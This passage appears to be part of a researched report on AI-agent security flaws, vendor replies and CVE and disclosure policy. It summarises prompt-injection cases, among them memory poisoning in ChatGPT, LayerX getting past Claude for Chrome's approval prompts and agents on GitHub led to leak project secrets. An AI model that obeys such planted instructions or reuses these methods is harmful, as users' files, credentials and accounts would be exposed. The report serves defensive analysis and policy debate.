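Researchers often wait for a fix before they publish, so the five fixes don't show that developers usually repair such flaws. The private reports are better evidence. However, Alt gave no exact count and didn't say when each developer received its report, and some may have received theirs only recently.

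One of the five was in a server from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that lets an AI assistant manage a customer's cloud account. Alt got past some of the server's identity checks and carried out unauthorised operations in a test account. AWS confirmed the flaw on 27 October and told users to upgrade. It had already published two bulletins about the server that year. In March, AWS's *CVE-2026-4270* (2026) described a way around the limits on which files the server could use. In July, AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) reported that the server did not enforce a customer's rules about forbidden operations if it failed to load them at startup.

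AWS has a large security staff and handled these flaws openly, yet it still had to repair one server's protections three times in under eight months. Smaller developers will probably do worse. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reports verified flaws in 118 MCP servers, averaging about two per server.

Alt's findings cast doubt on the assumption that product developers can keep up. After initial research by people, Alt used an AI tool to speed up the search, which then took three days. Attackers can use such tools too, and Alt's co-founder Noa Hen says businesses already receive more reports than they can deal with. The findings don't prove that OX was right about the protocol, however. Hen said the flaws came mainly from how developers had used MCP, and nothing suggests that changing how MCP starts programs would have prevented the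 AWS flaws.

### Measures against a whole class

A developer that can't stop a model from obeying hostile text can still limit the damage by keeping the text away from powerful tools, reducing what the agent is allowed to do, or having the agent ask the user before a risky step.

Radware recommends that companies separate an agent's permission to read from its permission to act. For example, one part of an email assistant could read a stranger's message and pass on only a date and an amount. Another part, which never sees the message, would prepare the payment. The stranger could still give a false amount but couldn't tell the second part to send files. However, the assistant could no longer act on an unusual but honest request in an email.

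ZombieAgent shows how such a separation can fail. OpenAI had kept memory and outside services apart within a chat, but a rule the attacker planted in memory still influenced later chats. Developers therefore have to treat anything an agent stores after reading a stranger's text as if the stranger had written it.

**Limiting permissions** reduces what an attacker can do, as the AWS flaw from July shows. The customer's rules inside the server could fail, but the permissions on the cloud account stayed in force, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) notes. If a customer had given the server a read-only account, an attacker couldn't have used it to delete anything. Claude for Chrome's nine fixed tasks similarly meant that an attacker who got through could do much less than before.

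Asking the user to confirm a risky step helps only if an attacker can't supply the confirmation. Before the May release, LayerX got past Claude's requests for approval by repeatedly sending "yes" through the same channel as its instructions. After Anthropic moved the approval to the side panel, LayerX had to find a way to avoid the panel's normal mode. The confirmation also has to show the user what will actually happen. LayerX changed the label on a page's sharing button so that Claude took it for something harmless, and a confirmation that repeated the false label would mislead the user too. LayerX recommends tying each approval to one specific action so an attacker can't reuse it.

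Figures on how much such measures reduce harm are scarce. When Anthropic launched Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without protections and 11.2% with them (That Privacy Guy, *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*, 2026). Even at the lower rate, an attacker making six independent attempts would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. The figures measure all of Anthropic's defences at the time together, so they don't show which ones helped, and both the models and the defences have changed since.

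The cases from 2026 are better evidence of how much was lost than of how often attacks succeed. Limited permissions and fixed tasks reduced what attackers could do even when an attack got through. But developers can restrict a browser agent only so far, because people want it to work in their email and other accounts. In August 2025, Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, repeated an earlier prediction that agentic browser extensions "cannot be built safely".

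### Whether to wait for the general repair

A developer that expects to fix a whole class of flaws may prefer not to patch each one. Engineers who write small patches aren't working on the larger repair, and attackers may soon get around the patches anyway.

Suppose the flaw that lets the email assistant pay invoices costs users an extra $190,000 a year, and the general repair will take nine months. If the company waits for that repair, users lose $142,500. If it patches this instance immediately, the work delays the general repair by a month, to ten months. How much users lose in that case depends on how long the patch holds.

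| Choice | Months exposed | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the general repair | 9 | $142,500 |
| Patch now, and criminals need three months to get around it | 7 | about $110,800 |
| Patch now, and criminals need one week | about 9.75 | about $154,400 |

As long as the yearly loss stays constant, a patch reduces total harm if it stops criminals for longer than it delays the general repair.

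By this rule, Microsoft would have a fair case for not blocking each new wording of Måløy's attack on Word, although ordinary criminals might need longer than Måløy's one day to find a new wording. Anthropic has a much weaker case for not fixing the forged click, because Sharma's one-line check would hardly have delayed anything, and users went without it for at least the 47 days between Manifold's report and its July test.

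A developer can also reduce the danger while it works on the larger repair. Anthropic could have switched off the nine tasks that outside scripts could start. Users would have lost little, because three of the tasks were practice exercises for new users and people could still have typed the other requests themselves. Users could also partly protect themselves by turning off "Act without asking", which brought back the approval step, but only people who had heard about the flaw would know to do it.

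Waiting also makes sense only if a general fix is coming. Anthropic had declined to change how MCP starts programs, so a product developer who left a vulnerable form in place had nothing to wait for. In the ClaudeBleed case, Anthropic had promised a complete fix but marked it as resolved too early. It could avoid this by retesting every report it has merged into a larger one before closing the larger report. For the forged click, that would have meant rerunning Manifold's six-line demonstration.

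## How does the verdict affect what the public is told?

When a product runs on the developer's servers, one fix protects everyone, but a fix for a coding tool on a company's laptops protects only the people who install it. The tool may stay at the same version for months until someone has a reason to update it. Often that reason is a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability. A scanner compares the software on the company's machines with the versions listed in CVE records and reports any match. If a flaw has no record, the scanner won't report it to the administrator.

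Developers seldom request a CVE for a flaw they don't consider a vulnerability, so users may not learn about it even when engineers have fixed it.

### Who assigns a CVE

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers. These organisations include software companies, open-source projects, research firms and national response centres. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to decide whether to assign one. That CNA is often the company that made the product. This is practical because the company knows best which versions contain the faulty code, but it also means that a company that rejected a report can get the first say on whether the flaw enters the public record.

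A refusal to assign an identifier is easier to challenge once the flaw is public. When a flaw is public, the CNA has 72 hours to respond. If it declines or stays silent, a supervising organisation called a Root must judge for itself whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must have another CNA assign the identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the flaw is still private and the developer sees no vulnerability, the researcher has to open a formal dispute, which has no such deadline.

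Under the August rules, a researcher no longer needs to open a dispute when the developer agrees that a vulnerability exists but doesn't want to assign a CVE. The researcher can go straight to a CNA of last resort. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs one, says disputes over refusals are common with CNAs that have a "bug bar", meaning they assign CVEs only above a certain level of risk. A researcher who wins such a dispute joins the same queue as everyone else. MITRE also accepts requests from researchers when a product's maker isn't a CNA and won't ask for a CVE itself.

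Disputes can go up through several levels. Under an earlier version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, the top organisation in each branch made the final decision unless a council of its peers intervened. A second version took effect in July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*.

Another change in August concerns secrecy terms, such as the rule in NVIDIA's reporting programme that researchers may not publish without written permission. A CNA must now offer a way to request a CVE without terms that obstruct the CVE's assignment or publication, or it loses its right to decide first.

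### What the rules make of the developers' replies

The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness that someone can exploit to do harm, or as conditions that allow a breach of an "explicit or implicit security policy". Because the policy can be implicit, a developer can't settle whether something is a vulnerability just by pointing to what it promised in writing. The table compares the common replies with the rules.

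| Developer's reply | Relevant rule | Is it a reason to refuse a CVE? |
|---|---|---|
| The class is known | Flaws that engineers can fix independently should get separate CVEs | No |
| The attacker could already do this | Behaviour with no security impact, such as greater access for an attacker, shouldn't count | Yes, if it's true |
| The behaviour is by design | Surprising or poorly documented default settings should count, but well-documented changes by an authorised user shouldn't | Sometimes |
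| Nobody can fix it | A flaw should get a CVE whether or not a fix exists | No |

The rule on independent fixes supports Thacker's complaint about merged reports. His email assistant could leak a summary by three routes, and each needs its own fix, so there should be three CVEs.

Under the "by design" rule, Anthropic has a good case for refusing a CVE for what happens after a user switches Claude Code to auto-accept mode, because the user has made a documented change. Its case is weaker when the user has only pressed Enter on a dialog with "yes" already selected.

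AI developers also benefit from an exception under which getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability. The exception would probably cover a new wording that gets past a filter for hostile prompts, but not a missing confirmation step before a payment.

Most of these rules use "should", which leaves CNAs a lot of discretion. But a CNA that can't reach a clear decision should assign a CVE. Other CNAs are also expected to agree when a supplier says a vulnerability exists, but the rules contain no equivalent for a supplier that says there isn't one.

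CNAs are not allowed to refuse a CVE solely because a product uses AI, but that rule doesn't settle which part of an AI system can have a vulnerability. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models fail in ways that resemble vulnerabilities but don't fit the definition. A CVE programme working group's draft playbook on the question covers prompt injection. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the programme, the group also thinks most problems arise in applications rather than models. On that view, a jailbreak that only changes a model's answer is unlikely to get a CVE, but an injection that makes an email assistant send files to a stranger could get one.

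### OpenCode's silent fix

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent from Anomaly. On 29 August 2026 Pillar Security, which had found the way around Antigravity's Secure Mode, privately reported a flaw in OpenCode on Windows. While a developer was signing in to a malicious remote MCP server, the server could run code on the developer's computer without any further click or approval. Pillar rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10.

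Anomaly replied on 25 September that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. On 28 September it released version 1.18.33, which fixed the flaw, but it published no advisory and requested no CVE. Pillar published its findings on 19 October. It warned that scanners and dependency alerts wouldn't identify the vulnerable installations, versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

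Anomaly had been through the process before. In January, GitHub assigned a CVE to a flaw that let people run commands through OpenCode's server without logging in, and the record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) links to an advisory on OpenCode's page. A maintainer who posts as thdxr wrote on Hacker News at the time that the team was still learning how CVEs work and received hundreds of issues a day. By September, inexperience was a poor explanation for the missing CVE, though lack of time may explain it.

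The threat-model reply makes sense for an MCP server that runs on the user's machine, because that server can already do whatever the user can. But connecting to a remote server, which runs on somebody else's machine, isn't supposed to give that person control of the user's computer.

Anomaly could still have made a hatchway argument. According to a copy of its threat model in another project's repository, OpenCode doesn't isolate its agent, and its permission prompts exist to keep users informed rather than to provide security. So even without Pillar's attack, a malicious server could try to get the agent to run a command. But that would work only if the model followed the server's instructions, and the user would normally be asked to confirm the command. Pillar's attack needed neither the model's compliance nor the user's confirmation, so it probably added a lot of risk.

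### Why fix something outside the threat model?

Infosecurity Magazine gives no explanation from Anomaly for the fix. There may have been no contradiction, since a threat model defines what users can rely on and engineers remain free to repair other things. Chen likewise held that the Windows driver flaw needed fixing but wasn't a security bug.

The repair also took little work. Pillar says the crucial part was an update to a library that OpenCode uses to open web addresses. The same release, which came three days after the reply to Pillar, added a new check on web addresses. This suggests that the engineers were responding to the report, although the library update alone could have been routine maintenance.

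A CVE for either the library or OpenCode would have given scanners something to match, but it's fair to ask which of them should have it. If the fault lies in the library, the CVE belongs there, and updating the library doesn't create a new vulnerability in OpenCode. But if a product could have used the library safely and didn't, that product should get its own CVE. This second approach has a precedent. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* describes a comparable flaw that a remote MCP server could exploit in several products, and one of them, Cherry Studio, got its own CVE.

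Developers have legitimate reasons to fix a flaw quietly. Criminals can use an advisory to find the flaw before everyone has updated. Writing one takes staff time, and a small team that does so for a flaw outside its threat model may have to do the same for many others. Administrators who receive too many alerts start to ignore them.

Whether withholding an advisory protects users depends on how many users it would persuade to update and how many attackers it would attract. Suppose 10,000 people have the vulnerable version when the fix comes out. The table shows their situation a month later.

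| What is public | Users still on the old version | Share of them attacked | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,000 | 1% | 30 |
| An advisory and a CVE | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| Only the researcher's findings | 2,500 | 3% | 75 |

With these invented numbers, staying silent works as well as publishing an advisory, because publicity triples the attack rate but cuts the number of exposed users to a third. The advisory would be better if publicity had a smaller effect on attackers. A smaller effect seems likely for open-source software, since criminals can compare the old code with the new and work out what changed even without an advisory.

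The worst result comes when attackers can read about the flaw and scanners still can't find it. A developer can't prevent that by staying silent, because the researcher may publish. In OpenCode's case, the silence lasted 21 days. Anomaly could have used that time to let people update, then released an advisory on the same day as Pillar's report. That would have kept most of the protection silence gives users while they update, and scanners could have started looking for the flaw as soon as it was public.

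### Three bounties and no CVE

Anomaly had at least said the flaw was outside its threat model. In a case that became public in April 2026, three larger companies paid researchers for their findings but published no CVE.

The security engineer Aonan Guan found that outsiders could take over AI agents that work on software projects hosted on GitHub. The agents read text that anyone can write, such as the title of a proposed change, and run on machines that hold the project's passwords and keys. With Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, Guan showed that hidden or misleading instructions could make three such agents publish those secrets on GitHub. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) includes the companies' replies.

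| Agent | Bounty | Company's reply | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | $100 | Critical, but the tool isn't designed to withstand prompt injection | One command blocked, warning added to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | $1,337 | Accepted | Extra instructions to the model |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub, owned by Microsoft) | $500 | At first a known issue, later an "architectural limitation" | None reported |

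Anthropic raised the vulnerability's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 after Guan showed that the attack could steal credentials, and paid $100 in November 2025. Its current policy offers the same amount for reports that lead to a warning in the documentation. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a warning that the tool should review only trusted changes. The warning also recommends a setting that requires a project's maintainer to approve every outside contributor's run.

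GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce and that posed no significant risk. Guan then used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had built a filter to keep these secrets from the agent, and GitHub reopened the case. In its final reply, GitHub said it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure further. GitHub probably did know about the issue throughout, but that didn't establish whether the filter worked.

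The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies published an advisory. Projects often pin such a tool to one version so it doesn't change without notice. Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned vulnerable versions and "may never know they are vulnerable". None of the companies answered Lyons's questions.

They could argue that the number of exposed projects was limited. By default, GitHub doesn't give secrets to changes proposed from an outsider's copy of a project, though some maintainers allow it. In the attack on Copilot, a maintainer also had to assign the attacker's request to the agent.

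The developers could also say that they had no complete fix to announce. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google's agent still had the same tools after the change, and that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with a different command. Guan hadn't tried a full bypass. Telling users in an advisory that the latest version was safe might have given them false confidence.

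But a CVE doesn't require a fix, and an advisory could have told maintainers to change the approval setting. The CVE rules recommend disclosure when people outside the company need to act or assess their own risk, which is what Anthropic's documentation asked maintainers to do. A warning in the documentation mostly reaches people who are setting the tool up, and won't reach someone who installed it six months earlier and has had no reason to look since.

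Anthropic did get a CVE for the flaw that Tenable found in another of its GitHub tools. That flaw looked like an ordinary software bug because a malicious server started without the model having to follow any instruction. In both cases an outsider could steal a project's keys. A maintainer deciding whether to update would care much more about that than about whether a language model was involved.

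The day before Guan's findings appeared, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led vulnerability coordination at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE programme (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). Anthropic has since hired her as its head of vulnerability disclosure, according to SecurityWeek.

### CVEs for flaws that nobody has to patch

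On 7 May 2026, Microsoft published three CVEs for critical flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot and in Copilot Chat in its Edge browser. The flaws could reveal information to people who shouldn't see it. Microsoft had already fixed all three on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install (PointGuard AI, *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday*, 2026).

A scanner can't use a CVE record for a flaw in a hosted service, but the record is still useful to customers. A hospital that let staff use Copilot with patient files can ask Microsoft whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix. Buyers can also see how often a service has had serious problems. The CVE programme has a tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services. NVIDIA, by contrast, assigns CVEs to flaws whose fixes customers must download.

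Microsoft published CVEs for Copilot flaws that no longer endangered customers and required no action from them. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, published no CVE for a flaw that maintainers could have guarded against, and the maintainers got no official notice of a danger that might still exist.

PointGuard, which sells protection for Copilot, describes the three flaws as part of a pattern of leaks between customers. Publishing flaws gives critics evidence for such claims, so a company that publishes looks less safe than one that handles flaws equally well but fixes them silently. Developers therefore have a commercial reason not to publish.

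### Confirmed, recorded and disputed

A University of Maryland study shows that developers can agree a flaw is real long before it has a CVE, and that the existence of a CVE doesn't mean developers agree the flaw is real.

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs that run language models for many users at once. These programs save time by grouping requests and reusing intermediate results. The researchers built a tool that sends many valid requests with varying timing and looks for crashes, delays and altered answers.

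In May the researchers reported 15 flaws, of which developers had confirmed 10 and two had CVEs. By July the count was 16 flaws, 10 confirmations and four CVEs, according to Brachfeld (2026), writing for the university. At least six of the confirmed flaws had no CVE. Delay, rather than concealment by developers, may explain much of this gap, because the researchers had further requests pending in May.

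Users would struggle to notice many of these flaws without a public record. In one test, a single client sending permitted requests almost stopped a server from answering anyone else for 47 minutes, and the server reported no error. In another, a model correctly answered 87 to a simple arithmetic problem, but answered 63 in all ten trials when a particular kind of request ran at the same time. A user who saw the wrong answer would probably blame the model.

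VulDB, not vLLM's developers, assigned CVE-2026-7141 to the flaw behind those wrong answers (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-7141*, 2026). GCVE (2026) now marks the record as disputed and adds that the proposed patch didn't work. The record and Tenable's *CVE-2026-7141* both include the objection that the changed answers could be benign, because vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive, and the grouping can slightly alter the model's calculations.

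The researchers had tested something close to this objection. When they ran the same problems alongside an ordinary request, the answers didn't change, which counts against a purely benign explanation. But the wrong answer was identical whatever text the attacking request contained. This would be expected if only how the requests were grouped mattered, so the result fits the objection as well as it fits the researchers' theory that stale data had leaked into the calculation. A working patch that removed the stale data and restored the right answers would be better evidence for the theory.

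Even a disputed CVE is more useful to an administrator than no CVE. CNAs must explain the dispute in the record, and programme members that display the record must show the explanation. An administrator who runs vLLM for several customers can therefore read both sides and decide whether to separate those customers. OpenCode's users, by contrast, had no official record of the disagreement between Pillar and Anomaly.

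### What the law requires

The CVE programme is voluntary, so its rules bind only organisations that join it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. The text adopted in 2024, before any later amendment, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026. They have 24 hours after learning of the exploitation to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Both go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

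The manufacturer sends these reports to authorities, not to the public, but must also inform affected users. The same duties apply to severe security incidents, but the final report has a different deadline.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, regardless of what the developer promised, so a developer can't exempt a flaw simply by placing it outside its threat model. The duty to report depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, not on whether staff think it adds risk. Attackers' behaviour can contradict the developer's estimate, as it did when the Lazarus group used a Windows flaw that supposedly gave administrators little new power.

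In practice, though, the developer applies the definition first. A company that is convinced a behaviour is by design may not look for attacks, and may not recognise one if a customer reports it. This is risky because, if an authority later disagrees, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The penalty rules are more lenient for some small firms and for non-profit stewards of open-source projects.

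The reporting duty probably didn't apply to the flaw in OpenCode. Anomaly released its fix 17 days after the duty took effect, but Infosecurity Magazine mentions no attacks that used the flaw. The Act also exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. OpenCode's code is free, but Anomaly also runs a service for teams, so an authority would have to decide whether the exemption applied. A chatbot that exists only as a website may also fall outside the Act, which covers online services mainly when a product needs them to work.

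Other EU laws mostly concern harm that has already happened. Data-protection law can require a company to report a leak of personal data, and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. A researcher's demonstration on a test account would not normally trigger either duty.

The Act's most important rule for silent fixes applies from 11 December 2027. Once a security update is available, manufacturers will have to publish a description of the vulnerability and its severity, the affected products, and what users should do. They may delay publication until users have had a chance to update, if they can justify the delay on security grounds. A company covered by the Act could still do what Anomaly did on 28 September, but it would have to explain the fix to users soon afterwards.

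## What can a researcher do after a report is declined?

When a developer declines a report, the researcher may be the only person outside the company who knows about the flaw. The researcher can send better evidence, appeal, involve a coordinator, tell other developers or publish. The terms the researcher accepted when submitting the report may rule out some of these options.

### Better evidence and appeals

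The easiest option is to address the reason the developer gave. If staff said that an attacker could already do the same harm, the researcher can describe a victim who would be safe without the flaw. If staff said the problem was known, the researcher can show that the flaw defeats a protection the company built, as Guan did when GitHub dismissed the report on Copilot. A more alarming description of the same attack will probably get the same answer.

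Under Microsoft's bounty terms, updated in November 2026, a researcher gets one re-review. They have to request it within 30 days and explain in writing what Microsoft got wrong, and the second decision is final. Because they only get one attempt, it makes sense to spend a week or two on further tests before objecting. Microsoft also forbids researchers from pressing its engineers or executives for a different answer outside this process.

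On HackerOne, the researcher first asks for an update in a comment on the report. After five business days without a reply, they can request mediation, according to HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide*. Mediation may restart a stalled conversation, but HackerOne doesn't promise that a mediator can overrule the company. Researchers also lose five reputation points when a report is closed as "Not Applicable", according to HackerOne's *Report States*. This penalty may discourage people from reporting borderline flaws.

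### Taking the report elsewhere

A coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact the developer again and publish its own account, though CERT/CC can't order a company to fix anything. Its policy is to publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, according to *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), a comparison of disclosure rules by the independent researcher binreaper. CERT/CC's note on the two jailbreaks that worked across many services included its own view of their severity alongside DeepSeek's reply.

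The researcher may also have agreed not to involve a coordinator. Anthropic asks researchers not to tell any third party about a vulnerability until they have Anthropic's written confirmation. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says the company accepts reports through a national response team, but its bounty terms forbid sharing a submission with third parties while Microsoft is dealing with it. A researcher who expects a dispute can therefore keep more options open by going to the coordinator first, but may lose the bounty. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, for example, limit rewards to submissions made through Bugcrowd's platform.

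If the same flaw affects other products, the researcher can report it to their developers too. Anthropic promises never to restrict such reports. If a second developer accepts the flaw and fixes it, that weakens the claim that nobody can fix it. The main drawback is the time that extra reports take. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Each extra report may also come with its own secrecy terms.

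HackerOne offers to contact organisations on a researcher's behalf, trying several times over 30 days. This could help with companies that have no reporting channel, such as the 96 that Piao and colleagues found, but it does little for a researcher whose report the company has already read and rejected.

### Tenable's reports to OpenAI

Tenable, which found the flaw in Claude Code's GitHub tool, has published the dates of its exchanges with OpenAI about several flaws in ChatGPT. In two of the three exchanges in the table, OpenAI stopped answering, which leaves a researcher with much the same choices as a refusal does. None of the three ended in a recorded refusal.

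The first flaw, in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), let an attacker get dangerous links past ChatGPT's safety check. The second, in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, let text on a web page plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory and leak what was stored there. The third, in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), let an attacker write a prompt that would run when a user clicked a link to ChatGPT.

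| Flaw | First contact | OpenAI's response | When Tenable published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links that passed the safety check | 10 December 2024 | Acknowledged the same day, then no substantive answer to six requests for news | Not fixed |
| Instructions planted in memory | 23 December 2024 | Several referrals to Bugcrowd, then no answer to six requests for news | Not fixed |
| Prompts that ran from a link | 15 April 2025 | A first fix that failed, then a second | Fixed, according to OpenAI |

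Tenable spent a week finding somewhere to send the second report. OpenAI kept referring it to Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's bounty, and Tenable replied that it couldn't use that platform. Tenable didn't publish a reason, but Bugcrowd's terms would have required it to get permission before publishing anything. On 30 December OpenAI wrote that the bounty programme was "the only way for us to assist you", but later that day a staff member said Tenable had the right address after all.

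The third case went better. OpenAI released a fix to all users within 15 days, but on 6 May Tenable found that the attack still worked. OpenAI asked for ideas and Tenable sent some. At the end of June, Tenable announced that it would publish in two weeks, and later set the date as 14 July, 90 days after its first report. OpenAI described its new protections on 11 July. The deadline may have sped up OpenAI's work, but its engineers were already working on the problem when Tenable set it.

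Waiting didn't keep the first flaw secret, because another researcher published a similar way past the link check before Tenable did. Some flaws also remained unfixed after publication. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) reports that several of its demonstrations still worked in ChatGPT 5 in November 2025, almost eleven months after the first report. It also describes a technique that leaked data a letter at a time through ready-made links, as ZombieAgent did, so attackers could read about the idea for almost six weeks before OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent.

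### A refusal that publication reversed

In October 2025 Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found that hostile text could make Claude send a user's saved chats to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue, according to his post *Claude Pirate*. After Rehberger published the findings, Anthropic said that data theft of this kind was in scope and blamed a mistake in its process, SecurityWeek reported.

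Publication seems to have brought the case to someone who knew the rules. A private objection might have done the same, as Tenable's did when it disputed Anthropic's first answer on the GitHub tool. The original verdict was clearly wrong by Anthropic's later account. Willison notes that Anthropic has since included this route in an article about risks its sandboxes had not covered.

### Who has to agree to publication

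In its bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' "right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover" but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until they have written confirmation from Anthropic. This works if Anthropic fixes the flaw and then confirms that the researcher can publish. It is much less clear what happens if Anthropic closes the report because it sees no vulnerability.

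The policy requires researchers to follow HackerOne's disclosure rules, which cover every closed report, even if the policy's own restriction no longer applies. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, revised in July 2026, a report closed as "Informative" or "Not Applicable" can become public only if both sides agree. The policy's own restriction may no longer apply because it covers only vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has decided, at its sole discretion, that there isn't one. The closing message might also count as the written confirmation.

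| Terms | After a fix | After a finding of no vulnerability | If the company ignores a request to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wait for written confirmation | Not addressed directly | Not addressed directly |
| HackerOne, default setting | Public within 30 days unless someone objects | Both sides must agree | Researcher may publish after 180 days, unless the programme forbids it |
| HackerOne, disclosure disabled | No publication | No publication | No publication |
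| Bugcrowd | Company must agree | Company must agree | No publication |
| Microsoft | Outline at once, attack details after 30 days | Not addressed directly | Not addressed directly |

Under HackerOne's 180-day rule, a researcher whose request goes unanswered can eventually publish, provided they have followed up at least every 30 days. A refusal prevents this, so a company can keep a rejected report private by replying "no" once.

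Bugcrowd is stricter. According to its documentation, its permission rule applies "regardless of validity or acceptance", and researchers may publish nothing if a company hasn't chosen a disclosure policy. Researchers also assign the rights in their test results to Bugcrowd. Bugcrowd advises those who want to keep the right to publish an out-of-scope flaw to report it directly to the company. This only helps researchers who know before submitting that the company will consider the flaw out of scope.

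Microsoft's terms tie publication to the date of the fix, so they set no date for a flaw that Microsoft won't fix. The terms require secrecy while Microsoft is addressing the report, so a researcher could argue that this duty ends when the case closes. Microsoft could reply that its conduct rules keep case details inside its portal until somebody discloses the vulnerability under its coordinated disclosure policy. A researcher who sets Microsoft a deadline for a fix forfeits the bounty. A declined report usually earns no bounty anyway, but Microsoft can still bar the researcher from future programmes.

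Other platforms can be stricter still. According to binreaper, Intigriti requires its own approval as well as the company's before a researcher can publish, and YesWeHack has no process for publishing. Zerocopter's secrecy obligation expires five years after the agreement ends.

These terms conflict with some of the reasons developers give for declining. If a flaw adds no risk, publishing it can't help attackers much, so a company that insists on secrecy to protect its customers is implying that the flaw does add risk. There is no conflict if the company declined for another reason, such as having no fix or considering a dangerous flaw the user's responsibility. Secrecy could then protect people from attackers, but it would also keep users from learning about a danger the company has left them to manage.

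In 2023, OpenAI's bounty required researchers to stay silent until OpenAI authorised publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, objected to TechTarget that issues OpenAI chose not to fix could still pose a significant risk, "and the public should be informed" (Culafi).

In its policy on assigning CVEs, OpenAI now asks reporters to keep details private while it is working on a fix. Read literally, that lets them publish once OpenAI has decided not to fix the flaw, though those who reported through Bugcrowd still need permission. OpenAI gives itself more freedom when it finds flaws in other companies' products, since under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* it may in some circumstances inform response teams or the public without the vendor's consent.

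Anthropic could remove most of the ambiguity by stating in each closing message whether the researcher may publish. If it wanted more time, it could give a date and a reason.

### Publishing another instance of a known class

Even a researcher who is free to publish has to consider whether another example of prompt injection would help anyone. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, argued in April 2025 that it often would. In mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he starts from the premise that nobody can fix prompt injection as a class. Blocking one prompt does little for users because another will appear, often the same day. If the developer then calls the problem "fixed", customers relax although the danger remains.

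Bargury thinks a successful injection shows the choice the developer made between a powerful agent and a safe one. Customers can't judge that choice without seeing what might go wrong. Bargury would still report mistakes in an agent's architecture privately, because the developer can correct those. Thacker similarly distinguishes an injection from the flaw that makes it harmful.

Bargury compares injections to malware, which security companies share openly instead of reporting each new variant to Microsoft or Apple. But these companies often share only a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a malicious file without letting anyone rebuild it. A hash of an injection would be nearly useless for defence because changing one word changes the hash. Publishing the text instead gives attackers something to copy. A researcher can avoid most of this problem by showing what the agent did without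 including the injection's exact wording.

After several Windows flaws had become public without warning, Microsoft wrote in *A shared responsibility* (May 2026) that releasing attack code for unpatched vulnerabilities is "never justifiable". It argued that early publication gives criminals the code before the company has had time to protect customers. This is a good reason to report a flaw to Microsoft first, but a much weaker reason to stay silent after Microsoft has seen the report and decided not to patch.

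Google made the opposite complaint in 2010, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Revises Policy on Reporting Security Flaws* (2010). It said vendors were using "responsible" disclosure to delay fixes, sometimes for years, while attackers found the same flaws independently. Two sets of researchers found the link-check flaw in ChatGPT within months, which suggests that independent discovery can happen with AI products too.

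Research on ordinary software gives both companies some support. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) used data from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure. Attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

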